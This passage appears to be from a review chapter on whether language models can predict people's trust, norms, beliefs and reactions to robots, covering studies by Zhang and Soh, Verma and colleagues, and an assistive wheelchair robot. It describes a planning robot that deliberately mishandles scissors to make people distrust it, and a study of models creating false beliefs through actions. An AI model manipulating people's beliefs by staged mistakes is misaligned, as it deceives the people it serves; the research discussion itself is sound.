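Zhang and Soh tested a version of GPT-3.5 and a smaller open model, FLAN-T5, on two datasets about robots. The first has 800 test scenes like the living room, each rated by 15 people. The second has 189 records of how much people trusted a robot before and after watching it attempt two tasks. They compared the language models with a model built specifically for each dataset. Soh and other colleagues had developed the trust model in earlier work.

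| Test (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | FLAN-T5 | Purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot manners, root mean square error | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust, mean absolute error | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |

Without training on either dataset, GPT-3.5 did about as well as the purpose-built models. Its lead on manners came from scenes where the robot worked in a circle around itself (0.787 against 0.876). When the robot worked in one direction, the purpose-built model was more accurate (0.664 against 0.695).

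GPT-3.5 did worst on vacuuming and mopping, where approval depends on how close people are. Among 89 errors on these tasks, Zhang and Soh found 56 in which the model predicted approval even though the robot clearly invaded someone's personal space. They asked both language models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone's space, and both answered wrongly all 56 times. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 got 15 right. In one wrong answer, it gave the nearest person's distance as 0.53 metres and the size of the working area as 2 metres, but still answered that the robot would not intrude. Both models are several generations old, so current ones may not make this mistake.

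The wording of the prompt also mattered. FLAN-T5 tended to predict that people's trust would not change. Zhang and Soh suspected that it was copying the earlier ratings, because the prompt presented them as answers to the same question. When they rewrote the ratings as ordinary statements, FLAN-T5's error fell from 0.211 to 0.165, while GPT-3.5's hardly changed. They could discover this only because they had people's real ratings, so a designer without such data might never notice a badly worded prompt.

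### Planning around predicted trust

A planner can use these predictions to choose the robot's actions. It looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γ^t · r(s_t, u_H, u_R, s_t+1), summed over all time steps t

where r is the reward for each step, γ again discounts later rewards, and u_R is the robot's action. The person's response, u_H, comes from the language model.

Zhang and Soh first tried this in a simulation from earlier research, in which a robot and a person clear a table. If the person lets the robot take the wine glass, they gain 3 points if it succeeds and lose 9 if it fails. They gain nothing by taking the glass themselves. Someone who cares only about points should let the robot try if they think its chance of success, p, is above 75%, since 3p − 9(1 − p) is positive only above that level. The robot never fails, but the person doesn't know this, so the robot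 may do better by clearing plastic bottles first to build trust.

Over 10,000 simulated rounds, the best planner using GPT-3.5 scored 6.17 on average, the same as a planner with a trust model made for this task. With either planner, the simulated person took the glass from the robot about 35% of the time. The language model could therefore replace the purpose-built model in the simulation, but these results are not evidence about real people.

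In the second experiment, 65 people watched videos of a robot arm passing dirty kitchen utensils and decided each time whether to let it. The robot could pass a spatula, a whisk and scissors correctly, but it always dropped the knife. Each correct pass earned 1 point, and dropping the knife lost 10 points. The robot therefore had to be helpful without leading people to trust it with the knife.

The basic robot ignored trust and passed everything in order. The planning robot used GPT-3.5's predictions. If someone had accepted the spatula and the whisk, it gave up 1 point by offering the scissors by the wrong end to make that person more cautious. In the basic group, 21 of 33 people let the robot pass the knife, compared with 9 of 32 in the planning group. The average score was −4.24 in the basic group and −1.88 in the planning group (p = 0.042). Because the basic robot ignored trust, the result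 supports planning around trust but doesn't show that a language model is better than a simple hand-written rule.

The deliberate mistake is also a poor substitute for an explanation. If the plan works, the total reward is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 point and the person takes the knife. If the robot could say that it drops knives, and the person believed it, the total would be 3. The mistake also suggests something false about M^R, that the robot can't reliably pass scissors. Zhang and Soh leave verbal communication to future work.

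Seven of the nine people who let the planning robot pass the knife gave reasons based on the shape of the utensils. Five had refused its help with the whisk, so the planner offered the knife, expecting them to refuse that too. They accepted, saying that the knife's handle was like the spatula's, while the whisk's was shorter and looked harder to grip. The other two had seen the robot fail with the scissors but thought the shape of the scissors made them a special case. The language model had no information about handles. These people had specific beliefs about what the robot could grasp. A planner could have represented those beliefs in M_h^R, but the prediction covered only whether the person would trust the robot.

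### Judging robots and judging people

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, gave language models the questions from three earlier studies with 126 to 239 participants each. In one study, people rated what a robot should do after events such as knocking a box off a table, with options including apologising, explaining and asking for help. GPT-4's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. In another, people rated how desirable, intentional and surprising various actions were, and the average correlation was 0.83. The correlation was 0.86 for how surprising a robot's action was, which is the judgement closest to explicability. These questions were about short episodes, and predicting whether an observer would expect a robot's whole plan is a separate problem.

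A high correlation means that the model ranks situations roughly as people do, but its ratings can still be too high. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 rated announcing the next action, or describing what was happening, 1.8 points higher than people did, so a robot that followed those ratings would talk too much.

The third study covered actions that people judge differently depending on whether a human or a robot performs them. GPT-4 mostly gave the human and the robot the same score. The differences between its scores had a correlation with the differences in people's ratings of 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise. Its success with robots in the other studies may therefore have come largely from knowing how people judge behaviour in general, which is worrying for anyone using it to estimate M_h^R.

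These results also relied on written descriptions by people who understood what had happened. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave GPT-4 video frames and dialogue instead, it described only half of the scenes correctly, and the correlation in the first study fell to 0.57. GPT-4 missed inefficient movements and a robot that forced two people to step out of its way, which are the sort of events a robot might need to explain.

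*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with newer models. Five language models read transcripts of conversations between a robot and 25 older adults and estimated how each person had felt. Their estimates of enjoyment correlated with people's own ratings at 0.46 to 0.72, but their estimates of how comfortable or strange the conversation felt correlated negatively, at −0.44 to −0.67. The researchers think the models mistook engagement for comfort. Scoring one set of answers in the wrong direction would also reverse the sign, so the result needs repeating. In a small live test, four people rated the strangeness of talking to a robot at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the robot's language model estimated 1.25.

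### The dispute over simulated participants

Psychologists have debated a broader version of this question. In 2023, Danica Dillion and three co-authors reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral judgements and people's, and suggested using language models to replace some study participants. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable in various ways.

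Other critics argued in 2025 that language models do not simulate human psychology, because they respond similarly to similar wording even when the meaning is different. The critics changed a few words in 30 moral scenarios, and people's ratings shifted much more than the models' did. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, answered that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They collected ratings from 727 Americans on 144 scenarios, half of them newly written, and found that GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97.

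The reply weakens the criticism but doesn't remove it, because some of the critics' changes were clear. For example, people disapproved of campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners, while GPT-4o-mini rated it almost as highly as campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones. That model is much older than GPT-5, but models are still sensitive to wording. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of models' moral verdicts, compared with 6.9% for adding a trivial detail. A robot's prompt is also a retelling, so the way f describes a scene could change the predicted reaction.

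Even a correct prediction may not reveal why people react as they do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared people's and models' judgements on 500 moral questions, along with their reasons. The models often agreed with the majority verdict but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promises. So a language model, like a labelling model, might predict an employee's reaction to the warehouse robot's detour without identifying the fact the employee is missing. Some systems therefore ask a language model to name the false belief.

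### Averages, spreads and individuals

Language models are now very good at predicting how much people approve of a behaviour on average. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read in church. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of participants. The comparison favours the models, because they were estimating the average while the participants were giving their own views.

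The models also tended to err in the same direction. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73 out of 9, while people's average rating was 6.43, perhaps because the model didn't account for hymn books and prayers. Claude and Gemini also rated it too low, so averaging several models wouldn't have removed the error.

Knowing the average is less useful when a robot faces one person. If m is the prediction, μ is the average rating and σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings, the expected squared error for a randomly chosen person is

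(m − μ)² + σ²

A perfect estimate of the average removes only the first term. Suppose half the employees in a warehouse rate a detour 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5. A model that predicts 3 matches the average but is off by two points for every employee.

A robot would do better to know how much people's ratings vary, but language models often get this wrong. Zhang and Soh divided the entropy of the model's distribution by that of people's ratings, so a score of 1 means the two are equally spread out. GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 and 0.59 on the two kinds of scene, so it predicted too much agreement. FLAN-T5 scored 1.35 and 1.23, so it predicted too little agreement.

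Dillion and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy depends heavily on how it is asked. Researchers often put the same question to a model hundreds of times and treat its answers as a population, but this was among the least accurate methods. Asking once for the standard deviation, or for the proportion of people who would choose each rating, generally worked better. A robot could likewise ask a language model what share of new employees know about the inspections, and start with that probability instead of treating every candidate mental model as equally likely. The study tested moral judgements and family values, not beliefs about robots.

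Describing an individual to the model produces only weak predictions of that person's answers. When Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 16,000 survey respondents in 32 countries, the correlation between its predictions and their actual answers was only 0.28. A newer model might do better, but these details are little help in predicting whether someone knows that a robot's battery is low.

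*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared current language models' choices with people's choices about what a companion robot should do at home. One hundred people answered questions about situations drawn from a set of 210. Seven models, including GPT-5.6-sol, answered the same questions while playing 16 different personalities. The most popular choice among GPT-5.6-sol's personalities matched a person's first choice 41.0% of the time and was one the person had marked as inappropriate 11.7% of the time. Random choices would have matched 10.3% of the time and been inappropriate 37.3% of the time.

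The match of 41.0% is better than it looks, because people disagreed so much that always giving the most popular human answer would have matched only 49.1% of first choices. When the questionnaire repeated one question, only 43 of 99 people made the same first choice again, though some may not have been paying attention.

The personalities didn't reproduce this variety. With equal numbers of responses, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per situation, while the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46, so a robot relying on the models would underestimate how many people want something unusual. The study measured what people want a robot to do rather than what they think it will do.

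### Predicting a change of mind

To choose an explanation, a robot has to predict how a message will change what someone thinks. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models make this kind of prediction in a study of 391 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements on three topics, such as a universal basic income, then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their agreement again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, simulated each participant individually.

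When the models were given a participant's initial opinion, five of the six showed no significant overall bias in predicting the final one, although their average error ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When they had to predict the initial opinion from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six failed. They predicted too many neutral initial opinions, and their predictions of the final opinions were then significantly biased too. A language model may therefore help a robot update its estimate of M_h^R, but can't be relied on to supply the initial estimate.

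The models also changed their simulated opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A robot using them might predict that a message will have a small effect on everyone, when it would change a few people's minds a lot and leave the rest unmoved.

The language models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no correlation with participants' rankings (between −0.04 and 0.02). This is a discouraging result for using such models to choose between a robot's explanations, but participants also disagreed with each other, so there was little shared opinion to predict. Reactions to plain facts, such as a report that a corridor has collapsed, may be easier to predict than reactions to a stranger's argument about basic income.

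## Asking a language model whether an observer would expect a plan

Trust and approval are only indirect evidence of M_h^R. A robot could instead describe its plan to a language model and ask whether an observer would expect it. If the answers were reliable, the robot could check every plan before acting, without anyone having to write down the observer's model. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this idea in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, using the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo available in late 2023.

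Whether an observer would expect a plan is a second-order belief question, and it covers legibility as well as explicability. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* argues that a plan's legibility depends on how the observer interprets the robot, not on the observer's own model of the task.

### Twenty situations

The study has five settings. In the first four, the Fetch robot carries a block between locations, a rover crosses a grid with blocked cells, a search robot delivers medical kits, and a port robot handles crates for a supervisor with incomplete information. Most questions in the fifth are about the layout of a grid, such as which of two obstacle arrangements makes the robot's behaviour easier to anticipate.

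Each of the five settings has one situation for each of four kinds of behaviour, which makes 20 situations. The last column of the table shows how often human participants agreed with the researchers' answer key, averaged over the settings, with the range in brackets.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Example with Fetch | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | The observer expects it, given a known goal | Tucks its arms, lowers itself, picks up the block and moves (key: not explicable) | 44% (30–60%) |
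| Legible | It narrows down the possible goals | Picks up the block and steps left, towards one of two possible destinations (key: legible) | 80% (65–90%) |
| Predictable | It narrows down the ways of reaching a known goal | Steps left when equally long paths lead left and right (key: predictable) | 83% (75–90%) |
| Obfuscatory | It leaves several goals possible | Moves forward but stays equally far from both destinations (key: obfuscatory) | 75% (55–90%) |

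In rough paraphrase, the prompt for the legible case places the robot Fetch and a block at location 1. The robot has to take the block to either location 2, on the left, or location 3, on the right. The prompt defines a partial plan as legible if the observer, addressed as "you", can tell which goal the robot is going for. The robot then picks up the block and takes one step left. The prompt ends with a yes-or-no question about whether "you" would find this partial plan legible.

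The second question is why the plan is legible, with three reasons to choose from. The correct reason is that the step made location 2 a clearer destination. Because this question reveals the answer to the first, the yes-or-no answers to the first question are the better test.

### Where people disagreed with the answer key

Verma and colleagues recruited 100 people online, 20 for each setting, and gave them the same text as the language models. About 70% of their yes-or-no answers agreed with the key, which the researchers take as evidence that untrained people can answer such questions. But on explicability, the behaviour that matters most for estimating M_h^R, only 44% of answers agreed, and in three of the five settings most people disagreed with the key.

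One of the three was the Fetch setting. In the standard example, an untrained observer thinks the tuck is unnecessary, but only 6 of the 20 participants said the plan was not explicable. When asked in the second question why the plan was not explicable, 17 chose the unnecessary tuck, but the wording of that question already implied that something was wrong. The order of the actions may also have made the plan look sensible. In this version the robot lowers itself before picking up the block, so an observer could think it was reaching down.

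People may also call a plan explicable because they would accept it, even if they would have expected something else. In one scene from the home-robot questionnaire by Xu and colleagues, the robot was low on battery and had a task coming up. Twelve of 17 people thought it appropriate for the robot to quietly keep the user company, but only one made that their first choice. A yes-or-no question about such a plan could make it look far more expected than it was.

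Overall, GPT-4's answers were close to people's. Verma and colleagues compared the answers using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.04 between GPT-4 and people and 0.30 between GPT-4 and the answer key, so they concluded that GPT-4 matched people better than it matched the key. That would be useful for a robot, which needs to predict people's reactions whether or not those reactions agree with the theory.

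This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistic compares the overall distributions of answers and can be small even if GPT-4 and people disagreed about individual situations. With two samples of 20, a gap normally has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test doesn't clearly separate GPT-4 from the answer key either.

Participants also rated GPT-4's written explanations of why each plan did or didn't fit the behaviour. The average ratings were between 4.0 and 4.23 out of 5 for legibility, predictability and obfuscation, but 3.47 for explicability. The lowest-rated explanation (2.4) was for Fetch's tuck, where GPT-4 wrongly said that the block was already where it needed to be. In the port setting, GPT-4 said the robot fetched a new crate after loading one, but in the plan it fetched the new crate first. If a robot had used these explanations to decide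 what to tell people, it would have corrected beliefs they didn't hold.

### An unreadable label and an unseen robot

Verma and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways they thought a good reasoner should handle. In the label test, the robot wears a label such as "Not a Legible Agent", which the observer looks at but can't read, so it should make no difference. GPT-4's accuracy still fell for all four kinds of behaviour. Verma and colleagues point out that earlier work treated a single error on such a test as enough to dismiss a language model's theory of mind.

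The labels contradicted the answer key, so a model that believed them would get the answers wrong. But the key is a poor guide to what people think about explicability. In the explicability prompts, the robot's label read "Explicable Agent", and most people who saw the plain Fetch, rescue and port prompts already thought the plan was explicable. If the label made GPT-4 change its answer to "yes" in those settings, it would have lost a mark for switching to the majority's answer. The researchers didn't give people the written version of this test, so nobody knows how many would have kept their answers.

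In the visibility test, Verma and colleagues added a sentence stating that the observer can't see the robot acting. They also added "Can't say" to the possible answers and counted it as the only correct one. GPT-4 chose it in one of the 20 situations.

Some of these errors are debatable. The prompts still describe the plan to "you", the observer, and ask whether you would find it legible or explicable. A reader could reasonably take this as a question about how the plan would look if they knew about it. The four questions about the layout of a grid don't depend on seeing the robot. But GPT-4 got at least 15 of the other 16 wrong, so it was probably ignoring the added sentence.

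A robot that wrongly assumes someone is watching might waste effort on a legible route, or leave out an explanation because it infers that the person has already worked out the reason. The robot may be able to calculate from its own map whether a person has a clear view, and could then ask the language model only about people who do.

### Asking the same question ten times

Verma and colleagues also asked the models each question ten times, expecting a system that really reasons about mental models to give the same answer every time. GPT-4 kept switching between "yes" and "no". GPT-3.5-turbo did worse and gave irrelevant answers.

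The main results come from a temperature of 2, the highest setting available. Temperature, τ, controls how randomly a language model chooses its next piece of text. If z_i is the model's score for option i, the probability of choosing that option is

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ exp(z_j/τ), summed over all options j

Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time at a temperature (τ) of 1. Ten answers would all agree about 35% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 75% and 25%, and all ten would agree only about 6% of the time. A high temperature also makes irrelevant words more likely, which may explain GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. The researchers report results for temperatures of 0 and 1 in an appendix, and those settings are closer to how a designer would use a model. GPT-4's switching between answers at a temperature of 2 is very weak evidence about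 whether it can reason about an observer.

Perfect consistency might not be desirable. If 14 of 20 people accept Fetch's plan and six don't, the disagreement is lost when a model always answers "yes". Xu and colleagues repeated a question and found that people are inconsistent too. But any variation in the model's answers should reflect differences between people, and the randomness added by a temperature setting doesn't.

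### A check with a real robot

To see whether similar changes would confuse people, Verma and colleagues filmed a real Fetch carrying out the legible plan and showed the video to 20 new participants. Eighteen called the plan legible. The researchers then attached a label to the robot's head, in print too small to read, and 17 still called the plan legible. When the researchers blurred the robot, 15 chose "Can't say" and the other five chose "No".

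These are the only human results for the changed versions, and they cover one of the 20 situations. By the strict standard that a single error counts as failure, people would have failed both tests. Participants looked at a blurred video and only had to report that they couldn't tell what was happening, whereas GPT-4 had to infer from a sentence what somebody else couldn't see.

Verma and colleagues also gave video frames, sampled at four rates, to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, which made its task more like the participants'. It passed the label test at every rate, although its answers varied when they repeated the question. With the blurred video, it never chose "Can't say". In three of the four runs, it reported that it couldn't see the robot clearly but still called the plan legible. This is stronger evidence of faulty reasoning than the written test, because GPT-4 correctly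 identified the problem with the view but didn't take it into account.

Verma and colleagues conclude that language models have no theory of mind and that their success on the plain prompts creates an illusion of one. The visibility results support a narrower conclusion, that a robot couldn't rely on the 2023 models to take into account what an observer sees.

### What the plain prompts already contain

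The plain prompts may also overstate how well GPT-4 estimated M_h^R, because some of them supply part of the answer. In the rover's explicability prompt, the observer expects the robot to go down three cells and then right two, and doesn't know that some columns are blocked. The robot goes right, down and then left. GPT-4 only had to detect that the two routes differ, so a correct answer shows at most that it can reason from a mental model it was given.

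The rescue prompt similarly states that the observer doesn't know about the properties of the medical kits. The Fetch prompt instead omits the fact that Fetch must tuck its arms before moving, so it gives GPT-4 no more information about this than the imagined observer has. But a real robot has this information, and its designer would have to decide whether to include it in the prompt. To omit it for the right reason, the designer must already have guessed that the observer doesn't know it, which is what the robot was supposed to find out.

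None of the five explicability prompts asks the language model to work out what the robot knows that an observer doesn't. A better test would give the language model everything relevant from M^R, describe the observer as, say, a new employee or a maintenance engineer, and ask what each would expect. The researchers could then compare the answers with those of real employees and engineers who hadn't seen a list of the robot's requirements.

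Three of the grid-layout prompts also contradict themselves. Under their rules, the robot can't pass through an obstacle, and there are obstacles in cells (2, 1) and (2, 2). But the route given as the only valid plan goes through both cells. Anyone who checked the route would find that the question made no sense, so a model's answer to these prompts, right or wrong, is poor evidence of whether it reasoned carefully.

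### Newer language models

Nobody appears to have rerun the 20 situations on newer models. The closest recent tests use stories about people's false beliefs, without robots. Verma and colleagues based their label test on Tomer Ullman's 2023 work. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of Ullman's examples, in which someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The person can see the popcorn, so they have no false belief. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed when small changes, such as making the bag transparent, removed the false belief.

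De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models passed the standard first- and second-order false-belief stories, apart from one partial failure by Grok-3-mini.

The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. Excluding two kinds of change, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning on and 7 with it off, while GPT-5 scored 8.5. The test is small, but it suggests that models that reason before answering are much harder to mislead than the models of 2023. De Haan and colleagues think the newer models improved by finding the right answer more reliably, not by reasoning about minds in a new way.

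Every model failed the other two changes, except that GPT-5 earned half marks on the first. The first used a transparent container, and the second placed objects on something instead of inside it. In one story of the second kind, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin then moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer is that Adu would see the flower on the suitcase when coming back into the room.

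De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the stories require the reader to picture the scene. If so, the weakness is serious for robots, because what people know about a robot's surroundings often depends on what they can see. But the intended answer is open to dispute, since somebody who remembers leaving a flower on a chest might glance there first.

Reasoning models may also attribute false beliefs to people who have none. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2025 benchmark paper in which OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered 100% of questions about false beliefs but only 36% of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o had the opposite weakness, with 38.5% correct on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. A robot using a model like o1-preview might keep explaining things that people already understand, while one using a model like GPT-4o might leave them confused.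 Both models are now old, but a test of any newer model would need to include both observers who understand the robot and observers who don't.

A robot may also act to create a belief, for example by taking a route that reveals its goal. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could create beliefs through actions in a simulated building. The models had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms until the characters held certain beliefs. Some of these beliefs were second-order, such as one character believing that another thinks an object is in a certain room.

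The researchers tested six models and 40 people on 600 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to outperform the people, all of whom had passed two practice tasks. On the tasks that required creating a false belief, GPT-5 completed 350 of 440 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 209. When the models only had to answer questions about the same beliefs, GPT-5 got 338 right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 355.

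These results also cast doubt on measuring a model's abilities with questions alone. GPT-5 completed 74 of the false-belief tasks even though it failed the matching questions. So a model might answer a question about an observer wrongly and still choose actions that give the observer the right impression.

However, GPT-5's success rate varied more with the setting than people's did. Its standard deviation across five settings, including a hospital, a hotel and a military base, was about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for people. Verma and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity to irrelevant details in GPT-4. So a designer who tests a model in a hotel can't assume that it will do equally well in a hospital.

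The simulated characters also carried out the models' instructions exactly, and their beliefs followed from what they had seen. People also bring assumptions to a robot, such as that it can drive with its arm raised. Tracking who saw an object move is useful for the rescue commander's map, but it wouldn't show what a new operator assumes about Fetch.

### When an engaged person finds a robot strange

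Once a plan is under way, a robot also has to notice when somebody finds the plan odd. The language models that Lockwood and colleagues tested could judge how engaged people were in a conversation with a robot, but they tended to rate people's comfort lower when people themselves rated it higher. Comfort here means the reverse of how strange people found the conversation.

Strangeness is closer to explicability than enjoyment is. Someone fascinated by a robot may have no idea why it is doing something, and may need an explanation more than someone who is bored. If a robot offered explanations to the people the language model rated least comfortable, it would tend to choose people who felt fine.

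In the conversations, seven of the 25 people reported both high enjoyment and high strangeness, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. The researchers suggest that what people say shows their enjoyment but often not their feeling of strangeness. The models' success with enjoyment may not require much understanding, because a simple program that scores the emotional tone of words achieved a correlation of 0.67, within the range of the language models.

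The researchers tried to rule out a problem with the reversed comfort question with 96 artificial conversations, ranging from happy to hostile. The strangeness ratings ran in exactly the opposite order to the mood. This result is inconclusive because hostile conversations arguably should seem stranger than happy ones, so sensible ratings would give the same result unless the researchers had already reversed the scores.

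Their small test with a live robot avoids this problem by comparing the participants' ratings of strangeness directly with the language model's. When one of the four participants talked with the robot about souls and consciousness, that person's rating rose from 2 to 5 over four turns, while the model's stayed at 2. The model could detect discomfort that somebody put into words. It raised its rating from 1 to 3 when another participant, after seven turns of steady engagement, told the robot "I don't want to talk to you".

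Emotion labels and pictures of faces didn't improve the ratings of comfort in the older recordings. But another language model had inferred the labels from the text, and the faces were artificial, so neither added information about what people felt. Real recordings might help, though facial expressions were a weak guide to surprise in the studies of robot errors.

Finding a conversation strange is different from finding a plan unexpected. In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was good at predicting how surprising people would find a robot's actions. A language model may therefore predict that an action will look odd but fail to detect that the person in front of the robot is puzzled by it. If an operator watches Fetch tuck its arm and says only "That's clever", the robot would still have to ask whether they know what the tuck is for.

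## Language models that suggest what the user has got wrong

A robot that correctly predicts an operator's surprise still has to decide which fact to tell them. The system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* waits for the person to ask a question, then uses a language model to look for the false belief that prompted it. The researchers, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, built it for a wheelchair with a robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments do everyday tasks.

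The user and the robot share control of the arm. When the user steers the gripper towards an object with a joystick, the robot offers actions such as grasping it, and completes the one the user starts. If the robot doesn't offer the action the user expected, they can ask why.

### A question about a greenish cup

In the paper's main example, the user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". The robot's model, M^R, has three parts: a database of known object types, a world model of the objects the robot has currently located, and an action model in PDDL. The action model lists the currently available actions, and the blocked ones with their missing preconditions.

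The robot has no formal model of the user. It takes the question to imply that the user thinks there is a greenish cup in front of the robot and that the robot can grasp it. The language model extracts the action and the object from the question, and the system compares them with M^R in four steps:

1. The language model looks for the object in the database, where "greenish cup" matches the entry for a green mug. If nothing matched, the robot would explain that it doesn't know this kind of object.
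2. It checks whether the action is available. If so, the robot replies that it should be able to do it.
3. It looks for the object in the world model. The green mug isn't there, so the robot explains that it hasn't located the mug.
4. If the mug had been there, the language model would have searched the blocked actions for a missing precondition, such as an empty gripper. If grasping was neither available nor blocked, the robot would explain that it hasn't been trained to do it.

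The language model mainly matches the user's words to the robot's labels, and a fixed series of checks finds the difference between the robot's model and the user's model of the robot, M_h^R. The system therefore does not need a copy of M_h^R.

The system's checks find a reason why an action is impossible, and the system assumes that the user didn't know it. Suppose the robot is holding an apple and the user asks why it can't pick up a thermos. The user may know that the gripper is full but expect the robot to put the apple down without being told. Telling them that the gripper must be empty wouldn't correct that belief. The system also stops at the first mismatch, so a user who asks about a hidden mug while the gripper is full will have to ask again once the robot has found the mug. It explains only why an action is unavailable, and the researchers leave questions about why a plan is the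 best one to future work.

### When the robot is the one in error

Model reconciliation normally changes the person's model to agree with the robot's. That doesn't help much if the green mug is on the table and the robot hasn't seen it. The explanation would correct the user's belief about what the robot sees, but the robot still couldn't grasp the mug.

The user can therefore contradict the explanation. If they insist that the mug is there, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) searches the camera image for it and suggests moving the wheelchair to get a better view. If this doesn't work, the robot adds the mug to its world model and asks the user to steer the gripper to the mug, which gives the robot the mug's position. If the robot has a precondition wrong, the user can say "But the microwave is open!" and the system updates the microwave's state in the world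 model. Users can't teach the robot new kinds of object or new skills this way, because that usually takes an expert.

The system doesn't check the correction about the microwave. This is sensible when the user has a clear view and the robot's perception is poor, but a mistaken user could replace a true fact with a false one. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a framework in which a language model uses dialogue to work out which fact is missing and whether the person or the robot lacks it. They describe a planned study but have no results yet.

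### Forty episodes

The researchers first tried the system on the real robot, which they steered and questioned themselves. They asked about a toy pineapple it didn't know, cutting an apple, a mug it hadn't located, the same mug once it had, and a thermos when its gripper was full. The robot answered all five questions correctly. In a second sequence, it grasped a mug and a thermos after they had corrected its world model.

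They then tested a simulated copy of the robot on 40 episodes, each with a photograph, a world model and a question, and ran each episode three times.

| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot hasn't located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which precondition is missing | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to recover | 16 | 78.1% |

Most of the errors about preconditions came from unusual labels. The robot's name for a kitchen cabinet was "ikea bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes took this for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92.4%, though this was measured on the same 11 episodes that had revealed the problem. Adjectives also caused errors. In an early trial, the language model concluded that a "greenish mug" was present because the world model contained a green apple. The poor recovery suggestions mostly involved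 moving the wheelchair the wrong way, which the researchers attribute to weak spatial reasoning in the small model they used.

A vision-language model that saw the photograph but not M^R did considerably worse on all three tasks, which makes sense because a picture of a closed microwave can't show that the robot believes it is open. The comparison shows that the explanations depend on the robot's own models. It doesn't show that a language model is better than, say, a menu where users select an object and an action.

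One of the researchers and a language model marked the answers against explanations written in advance. No users took part, so nobody knows how often the system would identify a real user's beliefs.

### What a "why" question leaves out

The same question can express different expectations. "Why can't you pick up the mug?" might mean "when you could pick up the apple" or "so that I have to do it myself". In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out the alternative that a "why" question leaves unstated. They gave 200 people 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group decided which alternative someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind, such as turning on the air conditioning. Other groups judged what could happen next, what was most similar to the event, or what could have happened instead.

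The meanings people chose correlated more strongly with what others thought could have happened instead (r = 0.82) than with what others predicted before the event (r = 0.58). A robot that interprets questions using only the steps the user expected beforehand may therefore pick the wrong alternative.

Among the language models given the same task, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models agreed in 6 and 5, and choosing at random from the three options would give about 5. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the alternative explicitly when they question a chatbot. The questioners in the scenes were fictional, so the study compares the models with other people's guesses, not with what a real questioner meant.

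Language models may also accept a false assumption in a question instead of challenging it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models that reason before answering were only modestly better at challenging false assumptions. The wheelchair system partly avoids this problem by checking the user's assumption against M^R.

### Choosing among changes that would all work

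Without a question to narrow them down, many sets of facts might make a plan look sensible. The model search used for Fetch selects the smallest set but has no basis for choosing between sets of equal size. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could choose the most plausible set.

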